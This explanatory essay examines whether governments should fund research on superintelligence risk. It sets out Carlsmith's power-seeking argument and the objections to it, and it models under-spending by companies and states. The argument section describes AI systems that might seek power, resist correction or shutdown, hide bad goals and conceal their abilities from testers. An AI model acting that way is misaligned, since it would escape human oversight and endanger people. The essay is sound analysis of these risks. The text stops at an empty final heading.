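# Public funding of research on the risk from superintelligence

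## What is superintelligence risk, and what kinds of research are meant to reduce it?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work, from chemistry to military planning. In December 2026 it was still hypothetical, though some companies said they intended to build it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but can never again decide anything important for themselves. Superintelligence risk is the possibility that building superintelligence would lead to a catastrophe on that scale.

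Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Some writers expect a fast takeoff, lasting anywhere from days to about a year, while others expect it to take much longer. The length matters because research and arranging the funding for it both take time.

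### The argument for the risk

There is more than one way to fear a superintelligence. A dictator might use one to stay in power indefinitely, for instance, and such a system would be doing exactly as its owner wished. The argument behind most of the research concerns loss of control instead. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set it out in six premises while working at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. They condense to four steps:

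1. People will become able to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans using an accurate picture of the world. Companies and states will have strong reasons to build them.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from ours, because it is much harder to build a system with the right goals in every situation than one that merely looks good enough to release.
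3. Such systems will have instrumental reasons to gain power, that is, reasons that come from its usefulness for something else. Money, computers and freedom from being switched off help with almost any goal.
4. People will fail to correct the problem in time, so that the loss of control becomes general and permanent.

In this argument, a system has a goal if it plans and acts to bring something about, whether or not it is conscious or has feelings.

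An AI system can end up with a goal that nobody gave it. Developers cannot write down everything that people care about, so they train systems on stand-ins such as a score or a human rating, which can differ from the real aim. Training can also instil the wrong goal even when the score is right. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes a video game agent that learned to open chests with keys. Collecting keys and opening chests had looked like the same habit in training, but when researchers put the agent in levels with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

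A key-collecting agent is merely useless, but the third step turns this kind of defect into a danger. A capable system with a mistaken goal might work against the people trying to correct it, because correction would stop it from reaching that goal. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

In Carlsmith's version of the argument, AI systems need to outperform humans only at some set of tasks that bring power, which falls short of full superintelligence. The argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff either. A fast takeoff would leave fewer chances for correction, but humans could also lose control gradually, across many systems and many years. Every step of the argument has to be true for the conclusion to follow. Carlsmith estimated the chance that they all would be by 2070 at about 5 percent, and raised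 the estimate a year later to more than 10 percent.

### Which step the sceptics deny

Some sceptics reject the premise that AI will become capable enough to be dangerous. Thorstad cites Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, whose 2022 book argues that machines cannot match human intelligence at all. That is a much stronger claim than the common view that powerful AI is a long way off. Someone with the common view rejects Carlsmith's date but can accept the rest of his argument, which does not depend on when the systems arrive.

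Others think that goals will go wrong only in small ways. Thorstad gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much whether people drink green tea, which would be misaligned but no cause for worry. The argument requires systems that care so little about human control, or so much about something else, that they would sacrifice human control to get what they want. Thorstad doubts that modern training produces such systems, and so do the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who point to how well language models grasp moral considerations. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

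This answer is some evidence that a system like this does not take its instructions too literally, which was a worry when researchers expected to program goals by hand. It is weaker evidence about what such a system would do if it had the power. Thorstad himself notes that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them. Such a system would presumably give the same answer.

The step from differing goals to pursuing power has drawn the most technical dispute. It is usually supported by instrumental convergence, a claim that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, stated in 2012. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as power because they help with a wide range of goals. Thorstad accepts that such things are widely useful. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it,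 because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A catastrophe would require agents to seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and he finds no good argument that they would. He thinks the attempts at mathematical proof also fail to show this. The best known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, uses a simplified model of decision-making in which most possible reward functions favour keeping options open, which being shut down would prevent, but a preference for open options does not establish that an agent would try to seize the world.

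*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers a qualified defence of the claim that agents with most possible final goals tend by default to seek power, at least if they are rational about means and ends. The paper concedes that nobody yet has a satisfactory general proof, but points out that Thorstad and Gallow, another critic, have shown only that the claim lacks support, not that it is false. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) also finds some merit in the objections but concludes that the argument deserves to be taken seriously. Thorstad's bank example seems to concede more than he intends. He leaves the bank alone because he has ordinary human scruples, and an agent with those scruples is already most of the way to being aligned. The dispute over power therefore depends a good deal on the earlier one over goals.

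Some people accept that a dangerous system might arise but expect someone to catch it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, the claim that humanity will have several distinct opportunities to prevent the threat. The paper considers the argument too weak to justify setting the risk aside. It is most persuasive if takeoff is slow and early failures are easy to see. It also depends on someone checking at each opportunity with a test that works, and developing such tests is a large part of safety research.

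The same paper addresses the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. This complaint does not dispute any step in the argument, and the paper found no empirical evidence that one concern crowds out the other. A few philosophers question whether a future without humans would be a catastrophe, some because they do not think that failing to create future people harms anyone. That position is coherent, but finance ministries are unlikely to act on it.

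How AI experts divide over these questions is only roughly known. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe). They fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. About 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. The survey's author sees this as a reason to explain the ideas better, but it could equally be that worried people are more likely to read about them.

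### How the field began

For the first fifteen years, only a handful of people worked on the subject. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, and two backers founded a small charity, the Singularity Institute, at first to hasten superintelligence. Within a few years Yudkowsky had decided that working on the danger was more important. The charity is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. Private donors paid for much of this, and in the later 2010s Open Philanthropy became the field's largest funder.

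Companies came next. OpenAI, which opened in December 2015, and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, both built safety teams in the following years. In 2021, former OpenAI staff started Anthropic, with safety as its declared purpose. Unlike the charities, these teams had daily access to the most capable models.

Governments entered the field in November 2023, when the UK founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI) and the US announced a counterpart. Canada added one a year later. The UK and US bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) that June. US policy had already changed in January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and revoked his predecessor's October 2023 order on safe AI. His own Executive Order 14409 of June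 2026 has a different emphasis. It directs agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled threats and to work with companies on AI security, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

### Four kinds of research

The work that these bodies do falls into four kinds, though many projects straddle the lines.

Some researchers try to make systems aligned. The most widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made chatbots usable. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then rewards the first model for answers that the second scores highly. The method relies on human judges, who cannot reliably rate work they do not understand, and a superintelligence would produce a great deal of work that nobody understands. Much current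 alignment research looks for ways around this problem.

Other research tests what AI models can do, or tries to work out from a model's internal activity what it represents and why it acts as it does, which is called interpretability. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic identified millions of patterns inside one of the company's models, many of which matched recognisable ideas. One corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in nearly every response. Current systems are still hard to interpret, however. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) also notes that tests can reveal failures but cannot prove that no important ones remain.

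A smaller group of researchers would rather design safer kinds of AI than fix the existing kind. Conjecture, a start-up, has investigated what it calls Cognitive Emulation, an architecture with deliberately limited abilities that would reason in ways people can understand and control. If it worked, it would resolve the worries about both goals and correction. But a safer design protects people only if developers choose it over more powerful rivals, which engineering alone cannot ensure.

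Research on institutions and strategy covers law, economics, international relations and enforcement. For example, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is now before the US House of Representatives. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would halt work on any system that takes at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train, until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Before such a law can have much effect, someone has to find out whether an inspector could tell if a data centre had secretly passed that threshold.

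### Safety in general and existential safety

The term "AI safety" covers much more than research on superintelligence risk. It includes helping driving software recognise pedestrians in fog and studying bias in software that screens loan applications, which have little to do with losing control of a superintelligence. Research on whether models conceal their abilities from testers is clearly relevant to that risk. Much other work falls in between. For example, a method that makes today's chatbots follow instructions more faithfully might also work on far more capable systems, or it might fail on the systems capable enough to pose the risk.

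Most published totals for AI safety spending combine research on existential risk with other safety research, so only a small part of a large total may go to existential risk. A rough way to separate the two is to check whether the researchers expect their results to hold for AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them. If a project doesn't address that question, it is probably general safety research.

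Private funding is also hard to classify. Safe Superintelligence Inc, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, has raised a reported $8 billion, according to Singh. The company says it will advance AI's capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the money pays for safety research and how much for capabilities.

### "Super intelligence" in US government documents

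Since the autumn of 2026, a change in official US vocabulary has made this harder still. On 29 September, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Only the name changes, because section 3 gives the new term the definition that US law already uses for artificial intelligence (the full text is in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). As Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises it, that definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which would seem to include a program that recommends films.

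An agency's "super intelligence" budget is therefore its AI budget, and doesn't show how much it spends on safety. For example, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university research, has a *Super Intelligence* page that describes investments of over $700 million a year in basic AI research, the use of AI in other sciences and workforce training. The page also dates the agency's support for "super intelligence research" to the early 1960s.

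The order does not change statutes, and agencies need not rewrite old contracts, grants or regulations. An agency's budget documents may therefore switch terms in late 2026 even if the money still funds the same work. The definition could also change. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new one for Congress to consider, and that nothing in the order requires the White House to publish the proposal. No proposal appears to have been published by December. Members of Congress have kept the older meaning. The House bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or that can act to destroy or disempower humanity, which is close to how researchers use the word.

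## Why might governments need to pay for this research?

The companies trying to build superintelligence can raise billions of dollars, and several already employ safety researchers. The usual argument for public funding, which comes from textbook economics, is that these companies would still spend too little on preventing a catastrophe, even if they understood the danger perfectly and nobody who worked for them was reckless.

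### Why a company would spend too little

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that nobody can easily withhold from those who have not paid. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper led by a team at Oxford and published in March 2025. The paper argues that much knowledge about AI safety is also a public good. The researchers and computers behind a discovery are scarce and expensive, but once someone publishes it, everyone can use it. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, and their rivals now train chatbots with it.

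A company that pays for such a discovery bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. If it doesn't pay, it also escapes most of the harm. When it sells access to a model, it agrees a price with the customer, but the other people whom a loss of control would kill have no say. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. Andrew Leigh, an economist and an assistant minister in the Australian government, gave a lecture on human extinction in May 2026. The Australian Treasury's transcript, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), opens under the heading "The last externality". According to *Import AI 459* (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Leigh argues that most economics deals with mistakes people can recover from. A recession ends and a country rebuilds after a war, but extinction leaves no later generation to repair the damage.

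Competition makes caution more expensive. If a laboratory holds a model back for six months of tests, it pays for the research and can also lose sales to rivals that did not wait.

Courts normally correct some of this by making companies compensate the people they hurt, but a company can pay only until it is bankrupt. A blog post of May 2026, *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, considers an $800 billion company that could cause $5 trillion of damage. The company can't lose more than it is worth, and since much of its value is goodwill, a $400 billion bill might bankrupt it. If so, any larger disaster would cost it the same, and it would have no financial reason to prefer a $400 billion accident to a $5 trillion one. After human extinction, no court would exist to order compensation. The directors would die too, which presumably worries some of them. But fear for their own lives gives them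 no more reason to prevent an accident that kills everyone than one that kills them and a thousand others. A director who expects a rival to build the system anyway may also see little to gain by holding back.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. Bankruptcy limits the company's loss to $10 billion, or 1 percent of the total. The company can lower the chance of disaster by funding research projects that cost $100 million each. The first project cuts the chance by 1.6 percentage points, and each later one cuts it by half as much as the one before.

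| Project | Cut in the chance of disaster (percentage points) | Expected saving to the company | Expected saving to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | $160 million | $16 billion |
| 2 | 0.8 | $80 million | $8 billion |
| 3 | 0.4 | $40 million | $4 billion |
| 4 | 0.2 | $20 million | $2 billion |
| 5 | 0.1 | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 6 | 0.05 | $5 million | $500 million |
| 7 | 0.025 | $2.5 million | $250 million |
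| 8 | 0.0125 | $1.25 million | $125 million |
| 9 | 0.00625 | $0.6 million | $62.5 million |

The company buys the first project but refuses the second, which would cost it $100 million and save it $80 million. The first eight projects would each save society more than they cost. The seven that the company refuses would cost $700 million in total and prevent about $15.9 billion of expected losses.

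Let *p*(*x*) be the chance of disaster after the company spends *x*, *L* the total loss and *s* the company's share of that loss. The company minimises *x* + *sLp*(*x*), while society would want to minimise *x* + *Lp*(*x*). If *s* is 1 percent, the company requires its last dollar to reduce risk a hundred times as much as society would require.

Sceptics of the risk can use smaller numbers. If each project did only a tenth as much good, four would still clearly be worth funding, and the company would fund none. Someone who thinks there is no danger would rightly fund nothing. The economist Charles Jones, whose work Gilson (2026) describes, has estimated how much actual spending would be justified.

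Governments could tax risky development, require insurance or set safety rules instead of funding research, so underspending alone doesn't show that they should fund it. But a rule can only make companies take precautions that someone has already worked out, and nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. A ban doesn't require that knowledge, which is a large part of why advocates of a halt favor one. If development continues, someone has to make these discoveries first, and a company has little reason to make them if it can't charge others for using them.

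### Why countries would leave it to each other

A government that cares only about its own citizens is in much the same position as the company. A country that would suffer 1 percent of the harm in the example would pay for the first project and stop. It would pay for nothing if another country had already funded the first project, because the next one is worth only $80 million to it. A hundred such countries would together fund only one of the eight projects worth having. This free-riding can happen even if every government is sensible and accepts that the danger is real.

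Large countries have more reason to pay. A country that would bear a quarter of the harm, roughly the US share of world output, would buy six of the eight projects even if nobody else contributed. Blomquist and colleagues apply the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" to states that gain enough from a public good to supply it alone. On this view, small states would still contribute nothing, but most of the research would get done.

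Rivalry could discourage a state from paying for this research alone. Blomquist and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. A state may hold back on safety because it fears that its competitor is spending its money on offensive AI or economic advantage instead. The countries with the most advanced AI are also strategic rivals, so the states best able to pay alone have the most reason to hesitate.

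How many countries need to contribute also depends on the kind of research. For some public goods, only the best effort counts. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a breakthrough in mathematically verifying software might be one, since a single country could pay for it and everyone could adopt it. For others, such as disease surveillance, the weakest effort counts, because an outbreak in the country with the poorest surveillance can spread to the rest. They include basic safety capabilities and monitoring in this group because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Common standards need broad contributions, much as controls on ozone-destroying chemicals needed the participation of both the countries that made the chemicals and those that used them.

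One generous funder could pay for a new alignment method, but the method protects people only if every developer of dangerous systems uses it. Developers refusing to adopt the method is a bigger worry than others using it without helping to fund it. Similarly, Clark reports Leigh as saying that no nation acting alone can fully protect itself from unaligned AI.

### From McGinnis to a Global Alignment Fund

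*Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010) proposed government funding as an alternative to prohibition, before most of the field existed. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, was responding to Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had argued in 2000 that people should give up the technologies leading to human-level AI. McGinnis thought no state would do so alone, because AI brings military advantage, and that if the US did, rogue states would have more reason to pursue it. He also thought a treaty would be harder to verify than nuclear disarmament, because a bomb needs a lot of infrastructure and there are few ways to build one, whereas there are many possible ways to develop AI and, he wrote, people could do the research in a garage.

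McGinnis did not share Joy's dread of AI, because he thought people wrongly expected it to have the drive for power that evolution gave animals. He considered indifference to human welfare a more realistic problem, and thought programmers could fix it by making the system weigh human values. That fix looks too easy now that developers train systems on imperfect proxies for the goals they intend. McGinnis still wanted the government to support "friendly AI", meaning AI that would not use its independence to endanger people, partly to give friendly systems a head start over other kinds.

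He considered offering a prize, but doubted that officials could define the finished product well enough to know when someone had earned the prize. He preferred grants like those of the US National Institutes of Health, with panels of computer and cognitive scientists choosing among proposals. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. The Singularity Institute agreed with him that a ban was infeasible but seemed to want no government involvement.

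Some parts of his case against a ban have held up better than others. Training the most capable models now takes large data centres, which are much easier to find than a garage, and the bill to ban superintelligence in the US House relies on this by setting its threshold in computing operations. Advocates of a halt can fairly say that verification has become more practical than he expected, but his point about military rivalry is harder for them to answer.

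Three years later, in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy compared research funding with nearly every other proposal. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) The alternatives included doing nothing, regulating research, giving AI systems a place in law and the economy, enhancing human abilities and abandoning the technology. Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation but doubted that states could enforce it worldwide. They broadly agreed with those who saw more research into safe AGI as the primary solution.

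The survey's main argument for this research was that the other responses tend to depend on its results. Laws governing powerful AI systems, for instance, need an enforcer strong enough to uphold them, which in the survey's view would eventually have to be a safe AI. Confining a system might help a careful team, but it would not protect against a careless team elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the survey, did this kind of research itself and so stood to gain from the conclusion. The argument holds regardless of that interest, except that a lasting halt to AI development would not depend on the research.

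The more recent case for funding is political. Philip Fox, who works at a Berlin think tank, argues in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025) that regulation loses politicians support while the public isn't paying attention. He argues that governments can spend on alignment in the meantime, because the sums are small, both parties can support protection from national-security threats, and countries without leading AI companies can join in. He proposes a Global Alignment Fund to which 11 countries, including the US, UK, Germany, India and Japan, would each contribute the equivalent of 1 percent of their public research budgets. He estimates that this would raise world spending on alignment almost tenfold.

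Fox does not assume that alignment is solvable. He argues that if a large, serious effort failed, policymakers would have learned something important, and a halt would presumably be easier to justify. This is a good argument as long as AI development doesn't get ahead of the research. Another danger, which Fox doesn't dwell on, is that a government that has paid into a fund can claim to have acted, and may then feel less pressure to pass the rules that would make companies use what the researchers find.

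### What companies and donors already pay for

Businesses don't want to buy an AI system that ignores instructions. AE Studio, which has an interest in the matter, argues in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* that alignment research is probably essential to staying competitive. That must be right for much of this research. A company loses customers when its chatbot makes things up or its software agent deletes the wrong files, and training on human feedback became standard because it made better products. If governments paid for work like this, they would mostly be saving companies money.

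But customers can only punish faults they notice. A system that hid a bad goal until it had the power to act on it would look like a good product and sell well until then. Research into distinguishing such a system from a trustworthy one has little commercial return, because the failure it prevents comes after the sales. Companies also have little commercial reason to fund research that might count against their own products. Sotala and Yampolskiy endorse Yudkowsky's point that safety research could show whole classes of AI design to be fundamentally unsafe, and that people should find this out before investing heavily in them. A company that has already invested in a design has good reason not to investigate whether it is unsafe. It also has little reason to develop tools for inspecting its rivals' data centres, since every other company would benefit as much as it did.

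Some companies pay for this research. Their staff may care about it, and a reputation for safety can help them recruit and deal with regulators. But a company under pressure from rivals may cut work that earns nothing. Badly designed public support could make matters worse. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may invest less if they have to share their safety advances while bearing the cost themselves. Governments would avoid this by paying for the work or for the sharing.

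Donors don't need a commercial return, and they sustained this field for years when governments showed little interest. That is the best evidence that the field can manage without government money, but it is weaker evidence that donors can supply enough. Fox put world spending on alignment in early 2025, from every source, at under $400 million a year. For this rough figure, he took another writer's estimate of at most $176 million from charities, companies and universities, added $100 million for government safety institutes and left a generous margin for error. Donors can also free-ride on one another, and a field that depends heavily on one foundation is vulnerable if that foundation's priorities change. Governments can waste research money too, but they can tax, which avoids the free-rider problem within a country.

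### Knowledge that is dangerous to share

A discovery is less like a public good when it is kept secret. Companies can keep methods to themselves for a time, and states may want to keep them from rivals. There can also be good reasons for secrecy. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox," in which safety research often needs advanced AI and its results can make AI more capable. For example, better interpretability might help people supervise a model but also help them build a stronger one.

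This is also a reason to doubt public funding. If a grant for safety speeds up AI as much as it improves control, the public may be paying to bring the danger closer. McGinnis's scheme would have sped up AI deliberately, since his panels were to choose projects that both advanced AI and safeguarded it. Blomquist and colleagues reply that some safety work can be separated fairly cleanly from work on capability, including shutdown mechanisms, monitoring tools, plans for handling incidents and safety tests. Alignment research and methods for supervising more capable systems are harder to separate. A cautious government could favour the first group, but it would then neglect some of the work that superintelligence seems most likely to require.

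Secrecy doesn't remove the economic problem. Even if a laboratory keeps a safety method to itself, everyone benefits when that laboratory doesn't cause a catastrophe, and it can't charge them for that benefit. Blomquist and colleagues make a similar distinction between the tools, which people can withhold, and the safety that the tools produce. Governments already pay for secret research, such as weapons research. But a government that funds a secret safety method may have to give it to developers in a rival country, because their mistakes could kill its own citizens. Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries, or publishing the principles while withholding sensitive details, but either would require rivals to trust a method that they couldn't fully examine.

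## How much would it be worth spending?

Economists have applied the methods governments use to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths to the risk from AI. The best-known attempt, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) by Charles Jones of Stanford's business school, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up about 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces in a year, to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think a catastrophe from AI is at least that likely, so Jones asks whether a similar sacrifice would make sense.

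The method needs a price for a life. US agencies use about $10 million, which they estimate mainly from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs. This figure is a price for small risks to many people. If a safety rule spares each of 10,000 people a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, it saves one life on average and is worth $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the US produces per person in a year.

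### Jones's model

Jones imagines a typical person who divides an income between consumption and safety. After about ten years AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and spending on safety makes the catastrophe less likely. The person should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar does no more good there than it would do in consumption. At that point

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. The elasticity of risk with respect to spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.

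For a rough lower bound, Jones assumes an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent. Consumption per person was about $56,000 in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 180 by the elasticity and the risk gives 1.8 percent of GDP. The elasticity looks modest, since doubling all spending on safety would lower a 1 percent risk only to about 0.993 percent.

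The full model replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve on which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. This falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk. These figures are based only on the benefit to people now alive. If those people also care about one future generation as large as their own, the baseline figure rises to 29.5 percent.

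Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in 33.1 percent of them, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Either cutting the baseline risk to 0.1 percent or making the spending five times less effective is enough to bring the best amount to zero.

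Jones wrote in the January 2025 draft that it was "likely optimal" to spend at least 1.8 percent, but changed this to "could be optimal" in the March version. The figures were the same in both. Jones still held the broad conclusion in January 2026, telling Gilson that the US should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

### A problem with the arithmetic

The full model's results seem too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, or about a quarter of the cost.

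The calculation appears to mix units. Jones counts the effect of ten years of spending on the risk, but the 180 in the formula is measured in single years of consumption, so the calculation includes ten years of benefit and, in effect, one year of cost. If the whole cost were included, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend in the baseline case would be zero. For the best amount to be above zero, the risk would have to be higher or the spending more effective. At a risk of 5 percent over the decade, with everything else unchanged, the corrected model gives about 8 percent of GDP a year.

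After the correction, the lower bound of 1.8 percent of GDP becomes a total for the decade, or about 0.18 percent a year. It differs from the corrected baseline because the two use different guesses about how much spending reduces the risk. The baseline assumes that it takes a year's GDP to remove half of the removable risk, so a few billion dollars would do almost nothing. The lower bound assumes an elasticity of 0.01, which makes the first few billion far more effective.

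The table shows how strongly the amount worth spending depends on the elasticity. It keeps the risk at 1 percent and the value of life at 180 years of consumption, and takes US GDP as $31 trillion.

| Elasticity | Jones's lower bound | Corrected, per year for ten years | In dollars per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8% of GDP | 0.18% of GDP | $56 billion |
| 0.001 | 0.18% of GDP | 0.018% of GDP | $5.6 billion |
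| 0 | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The figure in the middle row is still more than ten times Fox's estimate of what the world spent on alignment in early 2025, but the formula doesn't rule out the one in the bottom row.

Nobody has measured this elasticity, and it is hard to see how anyone could without past disasters to study. Engineers can estimate how many lives seat belts save because they have data from crashes. Jones claims only that 0.01 is plausible. The baseline run implies 0.275, over 27 times as much, and the other cases range from 0.058 to 0.701. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks beside the 0.01 in his slides for a talk about the paper (*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*). The true value could even be negative, if research meant for safety mostly helped companies build dangerous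 systems sooner.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

A separate argument doesn't depend on the elasticity, though it also requires a guess. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together, and define a global catastrophe as any event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. An American alive today would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

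Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures for the US government, such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit comes only at the end of the decade. Discounted at 7 percent a year, the benefit is $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80 percent of it would go to Americans who are already alive.

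The figure of 0.1 points is a judgement. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that all fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. Most of the money would go on pandemics. They allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so the package could pass the test even if the AI part achieved nothing.

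Their figures are more useful for estimating how little the AI research would have to achieve to be worth its cost. If a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion of research pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. If Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is spread evenly over the century, that is roughly 1/700 of the risk for the decade. Someone who expects most alignment research to fail could still think a reduction of that size likely. The same reasoning gives little support to spending several percent of GDP, because we can't assume that the hundredth $10 billion would do as much as the first.

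### Why not appeal to future generations?

Longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often give a different reason for spending more. They argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of good future lives. Shulman and Thornley sympathize with this view but don't think a democratic government can base its policy on it.

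One of their reasons is that many people reject the premise. The other is that the argument would justify too much. If the loss is overwhelming, almost any reduction in the risk is worth almost any sacrifice by people now alive. A government that took this seriously might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose inhabitants trained to restart civilisation. To pay for these, it would have to raise taxes and cut things like pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley expect voters would vote such a government out, and add that there are moral objections to imposing policies that most citizens reject.

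They also think that little would be lost by leaving longtermism out. The measures that reduce extinction risk most cheaply, including AI safety research, already pass the ordinary cost-benefit test. The measures that fail it tend to be less effective, and each adds less once the better ones are in place. Longtermists can still try to persuade their fellow citizens, and governments can count what people are willing to pay for their moral commitments. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending up to $1.65 billion annually on refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild.

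Ordinary cost-benefit analysis has its own weakness here because it treats extinction as the sum of 8 billion separate deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that people act as if they valued it that way, and tests the idea on spending to prevent asteroid strikes. NASA showed in 2022 that it could change an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier puts US spending on planetary defence at about $3 billion, on a generous estimate, and guesses that it has halved the risk from asteroids that could devastate the country. This works out at about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones's method would use.

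People may care less about extinction than the sum implies, or they may be bad at thinking about very small probabilities. Chevalier leaves both possibilities open. Low spending in the past doesn't show that low spending is right, and a 2023 survey found only 9 percent of American adults opposed to NASA doing this work. But if $0.75 million were the right value, the $10 billion of AI research would have to achieve about nine times as much to pay for itself, which is still only about 1 in 7,000.

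### Where the risk figure comes from

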